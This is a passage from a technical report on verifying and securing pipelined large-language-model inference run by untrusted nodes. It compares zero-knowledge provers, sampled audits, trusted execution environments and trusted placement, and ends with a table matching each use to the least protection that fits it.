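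Producing the proof is the slow part, though it has become much faster since 2024. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for complete texts generated by GPT-2, at 174 tokens per minute, and by a small Gemma 3 model, at 86. Checking took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the whole computation of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one workstation card of the type used in the GLM-5.2 run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the other system, FlashProve, as a way to detect a secretly substituted model or an altered stream of tokens. The speeds in the table count all the tokens the proof processes, including any prompt.

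| Prover | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | One workstation GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | One data-centre GPU | 111 |

FlashProve is fast partly because it proves 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, and partly because Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts, uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof certifies only the token that follows the window by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Sable certifies the whole reply, including any random sampling and the decision to stop.

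Both systems have high overhead. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A BeeNet worker earns about 0.02 cents for that many output tokens, though on smaller models.

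With an open-weight model, a trusted machine can replay the answer for less than it cost to generate. A proof makes more sense when the user has no such machine or must convince an outsider later. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds without the weights, so even a laptop without room for GLM-5.2's 464 GB could check it.

The proof also applies to a special version of the model, in which Sable replaces all the usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic. The nodes would have to run this version from the start. On ordinary text, its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The differences had less effect on benchmarks. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and school maths. A valid proof shows that the integer model gave the answer, but the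 answer can still be wrong.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) has the most natural design for a pipeline. It makes a separate proof for each block of layers. Neighbouring proofs share a cryptographic commitment to the activations at the boundary, so the output of one block has to be the input of the next. Earlier provers build one proof for the entire model. On a 192-core machine, one of them took 147.7 seconds to prove a GPT-2 response that took a tenth of a second to compute. Splitting the proof by layers made proving up to 4.83 times faster, because the parts can run in parallel.

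If each node in the GLM-5.2 chain proved its own stage this way, a missing or invalid proof would also identify the node at fault. But Sanjaya and colleagues had one machine produce all the proofs, and GPT-2 was the only language model they tested.

Sampling reduces the computation a proof needs, but it can miss a small alteration. The sampled proof in *Seal, Then Sample* took 1,259 seconds for Llama-2-70B. It always covers the beginning and end of the model, so the chance that it includes any given part in between is 1.9%, below the average of 3%. If the same fault were present in one of those parts every time, finding it with 95% probability would take 160 audits.

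*TensorCommitments* is far faster because it checks only selected numbers, within a tolerance. For a 13-billion-parameter model, preparing the evidence took 98.6 milliseconds and checking it took 12 milliseconds. It detected 96% of the attacks in its tests, which included added noise and altered prompts.

A change to one token is much easier to miss. Suppose the verifier checks 100 random numbers in exactly the right layer, and the node altered only one of 4,596 tokens there. The chance that the sample includes an altered number is

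$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4{,}596}\right)^{100} \approx 2\%.$$

TensorCommitments is therefore a better defence against a node that skips work than against one that changes a dose.

None of these proofs hides the prompt from the nodes that run the model. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that hides the request from both servers it uses and lets the client verify the result. The servers may be malicious but must not collude. For Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB. This is promising for confidential work, but the two servers must supply all the computing resources the model needs, which is the problem that led people to build a chain.

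### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that shields a running program from the computer's owner. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes a kind in which even the core of the operating system can't read the program's memory, and debugging tools don't work. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that the expected code is running. If node 3 runs a correct program in such an environment, its operator shouldn't be able to read the activations or alter them unnoticed.

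The attestation must cover everything that can affect the result. Before WhatsApp launched a feature that processes private messages in TEEs, the security company Trail of Bits audited it and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections. Meta has since fixed them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits warns that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. In a pipeline, for example, if the attestation covers the program but not the weights file, an operator can load altered weights and still pass.

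Protected hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof. NVIDIA reports that language models run more slowly in its graphics cards' confidential-computing mode, partly because of transfers between the card and the rest of the computer, and that software changes recover some of the lost speed. But every node in the chain needs this protection, because one unprotected machine among the six can still read the request and change the answer.

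That requirement excludes most volunteers. The cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless notes that TEEs run on specialised hardware, "not on the machines most people own". Networks that advertise consumer computing for private requests therefore often rely on the much smaller group of people who own such hardware.

Eigen Labs is trying to widen that group with Darkbloom, a network of Apple Silicon Macs. *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs*, which Eigen Labs published while Darkbloom was still in public alpha, says that each Mac has a key created inside Apple's secure hardware that users can trace back to Apple. It also says that the software encrypts each request for one particular Mac, blocks debuggers and other programs from inspecting its memory, and signs each response.

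These barriers are useful, but they are the vendor's claims. Eigen Labs says it removes the "practical software paths" to the data, which doesn't address what someone with physical access to the Mac could do. A signed response shows which machine sent it, but the user still has to trust the software protections to believe that the machine ran the right model. Darkbloom sends each request to a single Mac, so it offers no ready-made protection for a chain of consumer graphics cards.

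### Trusted machines and low-stakes work

Users can also avoid the problem by choosing who runs the model. leyten's plan to keep the leakiest stages on trusted nodes would also let each request take a trusted route. Placing stages 1 and 6 with friends would stop strangers from replacing the prompt or picking the output tokens directly. But four strangers would still run the middle stages. If 5% of strangers are malicious, the chance that the chain includes at least one malicious node falls only from 26% to 19%, and any of the four strangers could steer the answer or recover the prompt.

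Trusted placement therefore works much better when it covers the whole chain, as in a private network. A group without enough memory for GLM-5.2 could run a smaller model, such as gpt-oss-120B, on three RTX 4090 cards that its members already own. The model would be less capable, but no stranger could read or alter its answers.

Lin and Zhang use a similar rule for different kinds of data. Outside workers get public material, while sensitive jobs stay on machines that the customer trusts or the market's operator provides. A third tier, for confidential jobs on strangers' machines, would open only when protected hardware is mature enough.

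The remaining option is to send strangers only work where a wrong answer would do little harm. This adds no overhead and suits first drafts, brainstorming and summaries of public documents. But the stakes can rise when the work is put to a new use. An error in a summary of a medicine's leaflet becomes dangerous when someone uses the summary to work out a dose, so the user has to apply the stricter protection at that point.

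### The least protection for each use

The nodes in the table belong to strangers unless noted otherwise. "Replay" means that a trusted machine checks all six stages and both ends of the chain.

| Use | Least protection that fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, ideas and summaries of public text | Random audits | A node may slant an answer |
| Paid bulk work, such as sorting public reviews | Random audits, with pay on hold | A saboteur may alter a few items |
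| Answers that a program can check completely | Run the program; no trust in the nodes needed | Nodes may refuse or delay the request |
| A fact that someone will act on, such as a dose | Confirm it in an independent source | The source may be out of date |
| Important answers, with no trusted machine for a replay | Two copies of each stage, and a third if they disagree | Colluding nodes may win a vote |
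| Training data | Hold the batch and replay every sample | Small changes may fit within the tolerance |
| Code that someone will run | Replay, code review and security tests | The model may make its own mistakes |
| An agent that can spend money or delete files | Replay before every action that it can't undo | The agent may misjudge an action without any tampering |
| An answer that must convince an outsider later | A cryptographic proof of the whole reply | The integer model may itself be wrong |
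| Confidential requests | Trusted machines, or protected hardware, at every stage | A trusted person's computer, or the hardware, may have a security flaw |
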